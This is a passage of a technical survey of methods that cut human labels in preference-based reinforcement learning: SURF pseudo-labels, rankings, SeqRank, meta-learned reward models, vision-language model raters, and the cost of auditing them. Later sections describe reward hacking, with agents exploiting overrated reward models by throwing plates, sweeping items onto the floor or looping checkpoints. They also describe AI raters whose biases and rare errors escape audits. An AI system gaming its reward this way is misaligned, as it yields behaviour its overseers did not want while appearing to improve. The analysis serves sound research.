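### Pseudo-labels in SURF

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model answer some of the questions itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. The system draws a batch of rated pairs and a batch of unrated pairs four times as large.
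2. For each unrated pair, the reward model predicts which clip a rater would prefer. The likelier answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The system drops every pseudo-label whose predicted probability is below a threshold, which is 0.999 on three tasks and 0.99 on the others.
4. It trims all the clips slightly in time.
5. The reward model trains on what remains, using the loss

loss = L(A, B, y) + λ · L(C, D, ŷ) · [P > τ]

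L is the usual cross-entropy loss. A and B are a rated pair with the rater's answer y, and C and D are an unrated pair with the pseudo-label ŷ. The bracket equals 1 if the probability P of the more likely answer is above the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set λ, the weight of the pseudo-labels, to 1.

In a made-up example, the reward model's outputs add up to 12 for clip C and 7 for clip D. The predicted chance that a rater prefers C is then 0.993, which passes a threshold of 0.99 but not one of 0.999. Any difference between the totals above 4.6 passes the 0.99 threshold. For 50-step clips, an average difference of only 0.09 per step is enough, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1.

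A pseudo-label is the reward model's own prediction, so it contains no new information about the rater. It also has little direct effect, because training adjusts the model in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.007 in this example, compared with 0.5 for a human answer to a pair the model rates as even. The benefit probably comes from combining pseudo-labels with trimming. The model labels the full clips and is then trained to give the same answers for the trimmed ones, which makes its predictions more consistent across the behavior the agent produces.

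Trimming clips also produces more training examples from each human answer. The system starts with a pair of 60-step clips, picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, and cuts both clips to that length from separate random starting points. The lengths have to match because the preference formula adds up reward over the clip. One rated pair can yield about 1,400 trimmed versions, all labeled with the rater's original answer. These versions are nearly identical, so they add far less information than 1,400 separate answers would, and the label can be wrong for some of them. For example, if the rater rejected a clip because the robot fell in the last ten steps, a version without those steps is still labeled as rejected.

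### SURF's savings and a failed retest

Park and colleagues compared SURF to PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with five runs each. Both methods got the same number of synthetic labels: 100 or 1,000 comparisons for locomotion, and from 400 to 10,000 for the robot arm. SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks, and on four of them it matched training on the true reward.

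The largest claimed saving is on a window-opening task. SURF needed 400 comparisons to match training on the true reward, while Park and colleagues say PEBBLE needs 2,500, about six times as many. The 2,500 comes from the original PEBBLE paper, where the researchers chose it as a budget rather than measuring the minimum, so PEBBLE might have needed fewer.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Park and colleagues trained Walker with 100 comparisons. Pseudo-labels and trimming each improved on PEBBLE, and the two together did best, as they also did for opening a window with 400 comparisons and hammering with 10,000. SURF beat PEBBLE on Walker at every budget from 50 to 400 comparisons, by the most at 50 and 100, so the technique helps most when labels are very scarce. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance, as one would expect if it let in more wrong pseudo-labels.

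Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), retested SURF against PEBBLE and found no advantage. They ran the published code for both methods on three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with 100 to 4,000 synthetic labels per task. PEBBLE averaged 53 percent of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, and SURF averaged 43 percent. Bai and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune SURF, and some of their label budgets were smaller than those in the original SURF tests. But Park and colleagues had tested SURF on five of the same six tasks, so its advantage seems to depend heavily on settings.

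Earlier, Ibarz and colleagues tried semi-supervised training of the reward model on Atari, a category of methods that includes pseudo-labeling, and got no significant improvement. They list it among ideas that didn't work, without giving numbers or describing the version they tried. Learning from images can't fully explain the failure, because SURF with 200 comparisons also matched the true reward on Walker when the agent saw only images.

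### Ranking several clips at once

A rater can also rank several clips from best to worst. Ranking four clips in the order A, B, C, D gives six ordered pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. A ranking of k clips gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

These six pairs carry less information than six separate comparisons because some of them follow from the others. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Six separate comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, or 6 bits, while four clips have only 24 possible orders, or 4.6 bits. The limits in the table assume that the rater makes no mistakes and that every order is equally likely.

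| Clips | Pairs from a ranking | Bits in the ranking | Bits in as many separate comparisons | Bits from picking only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 45 | 21.8 | 45 | 3.3 |

Six separate comparisons can also show the rater twelve different clips, instead of the four in a ranking. In a ranking, one mistake can make several pairs wrong. If the rater puts D first when it belongs last, three of the six pairs are wrong.

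A system can train on the six pairs with the usual loss, but that treats them as six independent pieces of evidence. The alternative is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which takes its rankings from an AI model, describes it as repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining clips. For three clips,

P(A, B, C) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B) + exp R(C)] × exp R(B) / [exp R(B) + exp R(C)]

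This scores the ranking as a whole, whereas splitting it into pairs discards its joint structure.

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), agents in a driving simulator and a lunar lander game learned from 25 questions, each with three or five options. Ranking all the options worked significantly better than picking only the best one, and ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. The limits in the table for those two cases are also close, at 2.6 and 2.3 bits.

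These results measure the number of questions, not human time. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that rankings are more work for raters. Sorting four clips can take five mental comparisons, so a ranking may save some viewing time but little judging effort. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the extra work by building ranked lists from ordinary answers of better, worse or equal. With stored recordings, its reward model beat pairwise methods even when it had fewer answers.

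Response times are another source of information that requires no extra labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to rank comparisons by how strong the rater's preference was, and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. This could show how much better the winning clip was, but a slow answer might only mean that the rater was tired or distracted.

### Deriving pairs from a sequence of answers

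*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, which gets extra pairs from ordinary two-way questions by reusing one clip from an earlier question in the next one. One version compares each new clip with the previous clip, and the other compares it with the best clip so far.

Suppose five clips arrive in the order A, B, C, D, E and their true values are 3, 6, 2, 9 and 5. If the rater compares each clip with the best so far, the four answers are B over A, B over C, D over B, and D over E. Since D beat B, and B beat A and C, the system can add D over A and D over C without asking, for a total of six pairs. If the rater compares each clip with the previous one, the answers are B over A, B over C, D over C, and D over E. No other pair follows from these, so the total stays at four.

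Averaged over many random orders, comparing each new clip with the previous one gives about 1.39 training pairs per answer. Comparing it with the best clip so far gives 1.6 pairs per answer over ten answers, and approaches 2 for long sequences. Hwang and colleagues call this ratio "feedback efficiency", but it doesn't measure how well the agent performs. The derived pairs follow from the answers, so they add no information about the rater.

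The agents did improve, though, when Hwang and colleagues added SeqRank to MRN, which also uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the reward model. They used the same number of labels within each task and ran each simulated setup ten times.

| Test | Separate pairs | Compared with previous clip | Compared with best clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five locomotion tasks, average score | 409 | 452 | 528 |
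| Six simulated robot-arm tasks, average success | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Placing a block with a real robot arm, success | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

Quadruped accounts for more than 60 percent of the total gain on the locomotion tasks. On the simulated robot-arm tasks, comparing with the previous clip gave more pairs but hardly any improvement, so the number of pairs is probably not the main reason for the gains. Comparing with the best clip also shows the rater a good example of the task in every question.

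This version may also be easier for people. For 200 answers, a rater watches 201 clips instead of 400, and one clip in each question is already familiar. In a test with 35 people, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 2.2 for separate pairs, 3.0 for comparisons with the previous clip, and 3.9 for comparisons with the best one. Five of the participants trained agents from scratch with 200 comparisons, and agents trained by comparison with the best clip scored 48 percent higher than those trained on separate pairs. Five people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the direction of the result matches the simulations.

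SeqRank assumes that preferences are transitive, so it infers that a rater who prefers D to B and B to A also prefers D to A. The simulated rater's preferences are always transitive because they are based on the true reward. But if a person gets 10 percent of answers wrong, the two answers used to infer a third preference are both right only 81 percent of the time.

### Training on experience that nobody rated

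In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023) argue that a pseudo-label wastes information because it reduces the predicted rewards to a single choice between two clips. They add two losses that act directly on the reward model.

Their triplet loss compares the step-by-step rewards predicted for an unrated clip with those for a clip the rater preferred and one the rater rejected. It penalizes the reward model unless the unrated clip is closer to the preferred clip than to the rejected one by a set margin. If the agent took ten steps to get from one state to another, their action-distance loss pushes the distance between the network's internal representations of the two states toward ten, so that the reward model learns which situations are close together.

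Verma and colleagues tested this with synthetic labels on two tasks. With 1,000 comparisons on Quadruped, PEBBLE scored about 400, while the new method scored about 980, matching training on the true reward. With 10,000 comparisons on a sweeping task, the new method succeeded almost every time. Each loss beat PEBBLE when used alone, and combining them worked best. They took SURF's results from its paper instead of rerunning it. By their reading, SURF succeeded about 75 percent of the time at sweeping, close to PEBBLE, and showed no gain over PEBBLE on Quadruped.

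The triplet loss assumes that the rater would have liked any behavior that nobody rated, which is often false. Early in training, most unrated behavior is bad. The assumption becomes more reasonable as the agent improves, but even then it would make the reward model score a new kind of accident as good behavior. Ibarz and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they automatically labeled an expert's clips as better than the agent's. In Breakout, the expert never used the strong strategy of tunneling behind the wall, and the automatic labels lowered the agent's score.

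### Softer labels and a more cautious policy

With few labels, a reward model can become far too sure of the answers it has. The usual loss for a clear preference keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' total rewards grows, so training always pushes toward a larger gap. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, limit this with label smoothing, which replaces the weights 1 and 0 on the two clips with 1 − ε and ε. The loss is then lowest at a gap of

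ln [(1 − ε) / ε]

At ε = 0.05 the best gap is 2.9, and at ε = 0.01 it is 4.6. A larger gap increases the loss.

Their method, SEER, also restrains the policy. An agent tends to choose the action with the highest estimated value, and it has often overestimated that value. Errors in the reward model make this worse. SEER therefore learns another value estimate based only on actions the agent has tried, and it penalizes the policy for straying from the actions that score well under that estimate.

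STAR uses the same two techniques as SEER, has the same lead author, and repeats many of its results, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the six-task comparison in which SURF did worse than PEBBLE, STAR averaged 94 percent of the true-reward score, and the next-best method, MRN, averaged 70 percent. Bai and colleagues found that on Cheetah, SURF overestimated the value of its actions by 32 percent, MRN by 25 percent and STAR by 7 percent.

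The claims for offline learning are weaker. Bai and colleagues report a 29.7 percent improvement over the best existing methods with real human labels, but on average in their results, STAR scored only 3 to 5 percent higher than its best rival on mazes and locomotion, and slightly lower than a different rival on robot-arm tasks. They also taught four new behaviors with 50 human comparisons each, including a backflip for Hopper, which PEBBLE had also taught with 50.

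Label smoothing barely helped in *B-Pref*, so it does not seem to correct for wrong answers. Bai and colleagues used error-free labels in their online tests, so the problem there was having too few labels. They found that smaller values of ε worked better on tasks with more feedback, so label smoothing, like pseudo-labels, helps less as the number of labels grows.

### Confident mistakes

SURF's threshold applies to the reward model's confidence. That confidence is a good guide to accuracy only on behavior similar to what people have rated, where their answers have already corrected many of the model's errors. On unfamiliar behavior the model extrapolates, and its predictions can be both extreme and wrong.

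Suppose raters have taught a household robot to put dishes away, and they usually preferred clips in which it worked faster. The robot then throws a plate toward the shelf, which no rater has seen it do. Because the reward model has learned to reward fast movement, it assigns a 99.5 percent probability to a rater preferring the throw to a careful placement. The system accepts this prediction as a pseudo-label, and training slightly raises the reward for throwing. The robot then throws more plates, which produces more clips of throwing and more pseudo-labels that favor throwing.

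The rule for choosing which pairs humans label can make this worse. SURF uses disagreement sampling, which selects pairs on which the reward models disagree and so misses mistakes they all share. The reward model then labels those pairs itself, even though they most need human labels.

If a human rater rejected the throw, the prediction error would be 0.995, about 200 times the error on the pseudo-label, so the answer would strongly correct the reward model. SURF also recalculates its pseudo-labels at every training step, so old mistakes do not stay in the data once the reward model has changed. A few random questions might be enough to catch the problem, but only while someone is still answering them.

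SURF's experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because the synthetic labels were always correct and each agent learned a single task. A lifelong learner would keep meeting unfamiliar situations, where pseudo-labels save the most human work and are least reliable.

### Whether the savings multiply

Multiplying the savings reported for these methods gives an absurd result. PEBBLE's saving of at least a third is a factor of 1.5. Asking about recent behavior gives roughly a factor of 2, RUNE's exploration bonus 2, SENIOR 4, SURF 6, and SeqRank 2 if each extra pair counts as an extra label. Together they would cut feedback by a factor of 288, so a robot task that needed 1,400 comparisons would need only five, and five two-way answers can distinguish at most 32 goals.

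The savings from these methods overlap, partly because many of the methods address the same shortage. SURF gains most with 50 or 100 labels, so it adds less if another method has already made 100 labels as useful as 400. Most of the factors also come from comparisons with PEBBLE alone, under different settings, so those comparisons don't show what a method adds to the others.

Some techniques interfere with each other. Label smoothing at ε = 0.05 trains the reward model to be 95 percent confident about each rated pair, while SURF uses only pseudo-labels with at least 99 percent confidence. A system that used both would reject many pseudo-labels that SURF alone would accept.

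In the best available test, Bai and colleagues removed each of STAR's two techniques in turn. The fifth column below shows what the result would have been if the separate gains had multiplied.

| Task | Neither | Smoothing only | Restrained policy only | Both, if gains multiplied | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running, score | 492 | 580 | 609 | 719 | 714 |
| Opening a window, success | 10% | 41% | 50% | 206% | 65% |
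| Sweeping an object, success | 42% | 51% | 60% | 74% | 81% |

The combined gain was almost exactly the product of the separate gains on Cheetah, far below it on the window task, and above it on the sweeping task. Large gains can't keep multiplying on tasks scored by success rate, which can't exceed 100 percent. These results measure gains in performance at a fixed number of labels. To find out whether savings in labels multiply, researchers would have to measure how many comparisons each version needs to reach the same score.

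Savings can add up to some extent, since SeqRank improved on MRN, which already outperformed PEBBLE in tests by Bai and colleagues. But it is safer to base a budget on the number of comparisons one complete system needed on a similar task, such as SURF's 400 for opening a window, than to multiply separate savings together.

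## Reward knowledge from earlier tasks and labels from AI models

The reward models described so far start each new task from scratch, so raters who have taught a robot to open drawers have to start again with cupboards. A lifelong learner could reuse what its reward model learned on earlier tasks, or get labels from an AI model that can already recognize an open cupboard. Both approaches reduce the number of new comparisons people make, but they rely on earlier human judgments that aren't included in the new task's count.

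### Pretraining a reward model on earlier tasks

Many tasks have similar rewards, so data from opening windows and drawers could help a reward model learn to judge door opening. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used this similarity to make a reward model that adapts to a new task from a few comparisons.

Training one reward model on all the old comparisons at once would not work well, because the tasks conflict. A model that learned from opening a window and from closing it might end up rewarding neither. Hejna and Sadigh instead used a technique called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for weights that are a good starting point for learning. It repeats three steps:

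1. For each of several old tasks, the system adjusts a copy of the current weights slightly to fit comparisons from that task.
2. It measures how well each adjusted copy predicts the task's comparisons.
3. It changes the original weights in the direction that would make the adjusted copies more accurate.

In symbols, with ψ for the weights, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i, L for the cross-entropy loss, and α and β for the two step sizes, the update is

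ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

The expression ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the adjusted copy of the weights. The loss applies to this copy, so the original weights can be poor at every task as long as a small adjustment makes them good at whichever task it is for.

On a new task, the system resets the reward model to these starting weights whenever new answers arrive, then adapts it to all the answers so far. When Hejna and Sadigh kept training the latest version instead of resetting it, agents did worse.

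### The 20-fold cut in feedback

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on Meta-World, the benchmark that PEBBLE's robot-arm tasks came from. They pretrained the reward model on ten tasks and tested it on six others, with synthetic labels and five runs per task. They also ran PEBBLE with the same number of comparisons and with 20 times as many. The last column below shows PEBBLE's results when Liang and colleagues tested it for their 2022 paper on RUNE.

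| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE, 20 times as many | PEBBLE in the RUNE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 200 | 4,000 | 94% success with 1,000 |
| Close door | 200 | 4,000 | 100% with 1,000 |
| Unlock door | 500 | 10,000 | 64% with 2,500 |
| Press button | 500 | 10,000 | Not tested |
| Open drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 94% with 5,000 |
| Sweep object | 2,500 | 50,000 | 80% with 5,000 |

The few-shot agents succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the six tasks, and they matched agents trained on the true reward on every task except button pressing. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller budgets, and even with the larger ones it did no better than the few-shot method. On three tasks, the few-shot agents did almost as well with half the comparisons.

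The factor of 20, like SURF's sixfold reduction, is a ratio between numbers of comparisons that researchers chose, so PEBBLE might have needed fewer than it was given. Judging by the RUNE tests, which used different settings, the reduction is closer to twofold on sweeping and fivefold on most of the other tasks, although PEBBLE did not fully solve all of them. An estimate of lifetime feedback that uses the 20-fold figure therefore assumes a favorable case.

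The method also worked for locomotion. The simulated Cheetah learned to run at a new target speed from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000.

### Trials with people and with a real robot

One of the study's human trials used a single rater, an expert who knew both the method and the tasks. This person trained two agents per method on each of four tasks:

| Task | Comparisons per agent | Time to train four agents |
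|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a target | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Close a window | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Close a door | 100 | 1 hour |

The times include waiting for the agents to practice. The few-shot agents learned to close the window, while PEBBLE failed completely. PEBBLE made some progress on closing the door, probably because a robot can do that by slamming an arm into it. The pretrained reward model rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as a case where pretraining held the reward model back.

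When the system chose pairs by disagreement, the expert often couldn't tell the clips apart. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip pairs, counted the skipped pairs in the budget, and chose more of the pairs at random. The few-shot method's questions were easier on the window and door tasks because the pretrained reward model quickly got the robot to touch the right object. One of the method's last questions on the window task compared a clip of the window closed with a clip of it open, while PEBBLE's questions still compared arm positions that were hard to distinguish.

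In another test on the reaching task, four people each gave 48 answers per method. The few-shot agent beat PEBBLE for all four, but its performance fell when fewer than about 75 percent of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

The real-robot trial involved no human feedback. Agents learned in simulation from synthetic labels, 200 for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, and the researchers then ran the policies on a Franka Panda arm. When reaching, the arm stopped about 6 centimeters from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. When pushing, it left the block 6 centimeters from one target and 19 from another, compared with 17 and 28 for PEBBLE. Success meant getting within 2.5 centimeters for reaching and 5 for pushing, so the average result fell short for all four targets. The trial is evidence that pretraining helps on real hardware, but not that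 a person could teach this robot with a few comparisons.

### What the earlier tasks cost

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained their reward model for Meta-World on 1.5 million synthetic comparisons, 6,000 for each of 25 variations of ten tasks. A person taking three to five seconds per comparison would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours to provide that many. Fewer comparisons might have been enough.

Across the six new tasks, the few-shot agents used 4,900 comparisons, compared with PEBBLE's 98,000, an average saving of about 15,500 per task. If people had to provide the pretraining labels, the method would start saving human time only after about 97 new tasks. With a fivefold saving, that would take about 460 tasks.

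The experiment computed the labels from the old tasks' known rewards, so people didn't have to provide them. Most of the recordings came from scripted policies that could already do the tasks. A lifelong learner would not have known rewards or scripted policies, but it would have old reward models and policies that people had helped to train. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that for each old task, the system could label behavior from that task's policy as better than behavior from other tasks' policies. This would require no new human labels, but any bad behavior the old policies had learned would become an example of good behavior for new tasks.

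The old and new tasks were also very similar. The method assumes that all tasks share the same possible states and actions. The Meta-World tasks all use the same simulated arm, and its state is always a list of 39 numbers. Cheetah's new speed, 1.5 meters per second, was halfway between two of the ten speeds used in pretraining. In the pointing and reaching tasks, only the target's location changed. Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task very different from the old ones, training a reward model from scratch would be better. A household robot that had only ever handled objects might therefore get little help from that experience when it first had to judge how close to walk to a toddler.

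*PEARL* (2023) matches clips from a new task to clips from an old one and copies the preferences across, so it needs no new labels. The copied labels were right 75 percent of the time, and its agents succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a method that used scripted labels. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (2022), Ren, Liu and colleagues adapt the policy instead of the reward model, using a method designed to tolerate wrong answers. Hejna and Sadigh argue that adapting a policy probably takes more comparisons, because learning a policy is harder than learning to predict choices.

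### An AI model in place of the rater

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can answer questions about them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used such models to answer all of an agent's comparisons from a one-sentence goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope". Their system works as follows:

1. It draws two images at random from the agent's experience.
2. It asks the model to describe each image and any difference between them in how well they achieve the goal.
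3. It gives the model its own description and asks which image is better, or whether there is no clear difference.
4. It discards unclear pairs and trains the reward model on the rest. The agent then learns as in PEBBLE.

On three of the four tasks in their comparison, Wang and colleagues trained better agents by asking the model for a description first than by asking for the answer directly. They also found that asking the model to compare images worked better than asking it to score each one from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, most of the scores were zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero for everything.

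The AI model answered up to 20,000 questions per task, and people answered none. On six of seven tasks, agents did at least as well as those trained on synthetic labels. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the benchmark's true reward also includes credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. They did worse at folding a cloth, where the budget was only 500 questions because access to the model was limited.

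People still had to prepare the tasks. Wang and colleagues moved the camera so that the object was easy to see, started the gripper close to it, and made the robot invisible in the images for the three Meta-World tasks. Each question compared two still images, so a model could not detect that a robot had moved too fast or hit something on the way. Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true reward, not human raters' answers. The models gave more right answers than wrong ones on every task and, like people, did worse when the two images were similar.

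Wang and colleagues credit earlier work on language models with the same idea, namely Constitutional AI (2022), which mixed preference labels from people with labels from a language model, and Motif, in which a language model compared written descriptions of situations in the game NetHack. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses the procedure from *RL-VLM-F* to label stored recordings of real robots.

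### Dividing the labels between people and AI

AI labels can also replace only some of the human ones. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, used a simpler kind of vision-language model, which measures how closely an image matches a sentence. The system adds up these scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. It then looks at the probability that the reward model gives to the same answer:

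- If the probability is high, the system accepts the AI label.
- If it is very low, the system assumes that the AI label is wrong and reverses it.
- If it is in between, the pair goes into a pool from which the system draws questions for a person.

The human answers train the reward model and two small layers added to the vision-language model. These layers also learn to predict the action that led from one image to the next, which helps the vision-language model adapt as the agent's behavior changes.

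On five Meta-World tasks, the system matched PEBBLE's performance with 1,000 human labels, compared with PEBBLE's 2,000. It needed 500 when it started from a vision-language model already adapted to a related task. The two transfers were again between similar tasks, from closing a door to closing a drawer and from closing a window to opening one. Training on AI labels alone failed, with or without the filter.

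This saving is much smaller than that of *RL-VLM-F*, which used no human labels. The most likely reason is the quality of the AI rater. Ghosh and colleagues used a small model that matches images to text, while Wang and colleagues used Gemini Pro and GPT-4V. The tasks and setups also differed.

When the AI rater and the reward model strongly disagree, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a person could determine which. With this filter, the system instead uses the reward model's judgment without consulting a person. As with pseudo-labels, a confident mistake in the reward model can then become training data, and this weakness would matter more over a learner's long life.

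### How often AI raters agree with people

The best evidence on how well AI reward models agree with people comes from real-world robots. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, used recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites give robots tasks and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They tested three AI reward models, including one that asks GPT-5 to judge the video, and counted how often each ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator.

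| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 72 to 77% |
| Turning an object or pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using a tool | 52 to 62% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from the people, since human raters also make mistakes on close pairs.

If the errors were random, enough cheap AI labels could make up for them. At 75 percent agreement, each label carries 0.19 bits, so about three labels would provide as much information as one comparison from a person who errs 10 percent of the time. At 57 percent agreement, it would take about 37 labels, which may still be practical to collect from a machine.

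But the AI models erred in a consistent way, giving too much credit to behavior that looked like progress, even when it was unsafe or careless. In one video, the robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. In another, two of the models kept raising the reward while the robot spilled nuts outside the plate. More labels would only reinforce this preference, as they would a human rater's consistent bias.

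Tian and colleagues argue that the cause is a shortage of recorded failures, because robotics researchers usually keep only the successes. When they described typical failures to GPT-5 in words, agreement barely improved. Adding videos of the failures raised agreement by about 8 percent on simple tasks. Adding step-by-step rewards for the failed attempts, chosen to be consistent with human preferences, raised it by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use. A modest number of well-chosen human judgments therefore seems to correct some of the pattern, but much of the disagreement remains.

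Other studies report related failures:

- *DAPPER* (2025) notes that vision-language models are often overconfident when they choose between clips, which is a problem for any system that calls a person only when the model is unsure.
- In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot had to put an onion in a pot but put an egg on the pot instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, and four AI raters gave it 4 or 5. The paper chose the example to promote its own model, which gave it a 1.
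- *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns models that give contradictory rewards to the same behavior when someone paraphrases the instruction.

### Training a robot on AI rewards

Agreement matters because of its effect on the agent, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured on a real robot arm in *RoboReward*. They trained an AI rater that scores a whole attempt from 1 to 5, and compared it with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and with a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials after training.

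| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each result comes from 20 trials. The person and RoboReward differ by five successes on one task and two on the other, so the true size of the difference is uncertain. Gemini's poor result on the toy is harder to attribute to chance.

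This experiment required little human feedback to begin with. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts. A hundred or so yes-or-no answers were apparently enough because the robot started with a policy trained on recorded demonstrations. For a robot like this, replacing the human rater would save perhaps an hour or two of human time per task, with some loss of performance.

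Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested 22 models on 2,831 recorded attempts whose scores people had verified. RoboReward was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5. Accuracy varied greatly between settings, with GPT-5's error at 0.28 on one collection of recordings and 1.37 on another. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a lifelong learner would still need an estimate of its AI rater's accuracy in each new setting.

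### An auditing budget or a hidden one

These results support two opposing views of AI labels. The optimistic view is that AI models can do nearly all the rating, and people only need to check a sample of the answers. The agents in *RL-VLM-F* learned without any human labels, and AI raters are improving. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots trained with its general-purpose reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots trained with the best alternatives.

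One objection is that the human judgments have only moved to an earlier stage, where they are harder to inspect. *Robometer* learned from over a million recordings without new human annotation. Its training pairs rank an expert's attempt above a failed one and a video played forward above one with a section reversed, and they treat good behavior for one instruction as bad for another. *VLP* (2025) also derives preferences from the quality of a recording and whether it matches the instruction. Someone chose these rules once for every task, based on a judgment about what people want, and the rules don't cover whether a particular family minds a robot that puts things away noisily. RoboReward's training data includes human scores from RoboArena, but also many videos that other AI models labeled as failures by changing the instruction.

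Both views are partly right, and the kind of error determines which matters more. An audit can measure common mistakes quickly. If an AI rater is wrong on a quarter of pairs, a person who checks 400 random pairs can estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points in 20 to 33 minutes. Rare mistakes are much harder to find. Suppose the AI rater prefers dangerous behavior by the robot in one pair out of 10,000. A sample of 400 has only a 4 percent chance of including such a pair. For a 95 percent chance, a person would have to check about 30,000 pairs, which takes 25 to 42 hours.

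The audit could concentrate on pairs where the AI rater has low confidence, but an overconfident rater will have high confidence in some of its worst answers, so the audit could miss them. Tian and colleagues similarly point out that when a reward model has been shown only successes, it is very hard to estimate how often it wrongly approves of failures. To show that the AI rater recognizes dangerous behavior, an audit would need examples that people had deliberately looked for and judged themselves. A lifelong learner would also need new audits as its behavior changed, because an error rate measured on old clips may not apply to new ones.

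## What happens when human feedback stops

A reward model can keep scoring an agent's behavior after people stop giving feedback. If the scores stayed accurate, people could teach an agent once and then let it learn alone for years. But in several experiments without fresh feedback, agents learned behavior that scored well on the reward model and badly on the true reward. In a few short tasks, agents kept improving.

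### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model is most accurate on behavior similar to what people have rated, and it can badly overrate other behavior, as with the thrown plates. Training pushes the policy toward whatever has the highest predicted reward, so the agent is likely to find behavior that the model overrates.

Suppose a robot can clear a table in 1,000 ways, each worth between 0 and 1 to its owner. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly. The other way is to sweep everything onto the floor, which is worth 0, but no rater has seen it and the reward model gives it a 3. The model's average error over all 1,000 ways is only 0.003, but an agent that picks the highest-scoring way will sweep everything onto the floor every time, where the model's error is 3.

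Raters would soon correct this mistake if they were still answering questions. Without new answers, the score stays at 3. The predicted reward is the only measure still available, and it has roughly tripled, so performance appears to have improved.

A reward model does less damage when it underrates a behavior than when it overrates one, because the agent avoids behavior that is underrated. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue that overly generous rewards account for most of the examples in a 2020 collection of reward hacking cases. In one of their examples, a racing agent circles through the same checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

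### Comparisons from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues tested agents that received all their feedback at the start of training. The agents got roughly the usual number of synthetic labels (700 for the robots and at least 5,000 for Atari), but every label compared clips of early behavior. The agents did poorly. As they learned, they reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

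In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. This is probably because an untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips contain many examples of losing and very few of winning.

The number of labels had hardly changed, so the failure came from their timing. The test is also harsh, because a lifelong learner whose raters left after a year would have a reward model trained on much more varied and skillful behavior than the one tested here.

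### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues ran a test closer to that case. They started with successful Atari runs in which the reward model received 6,800 synthetic labels throughout training. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

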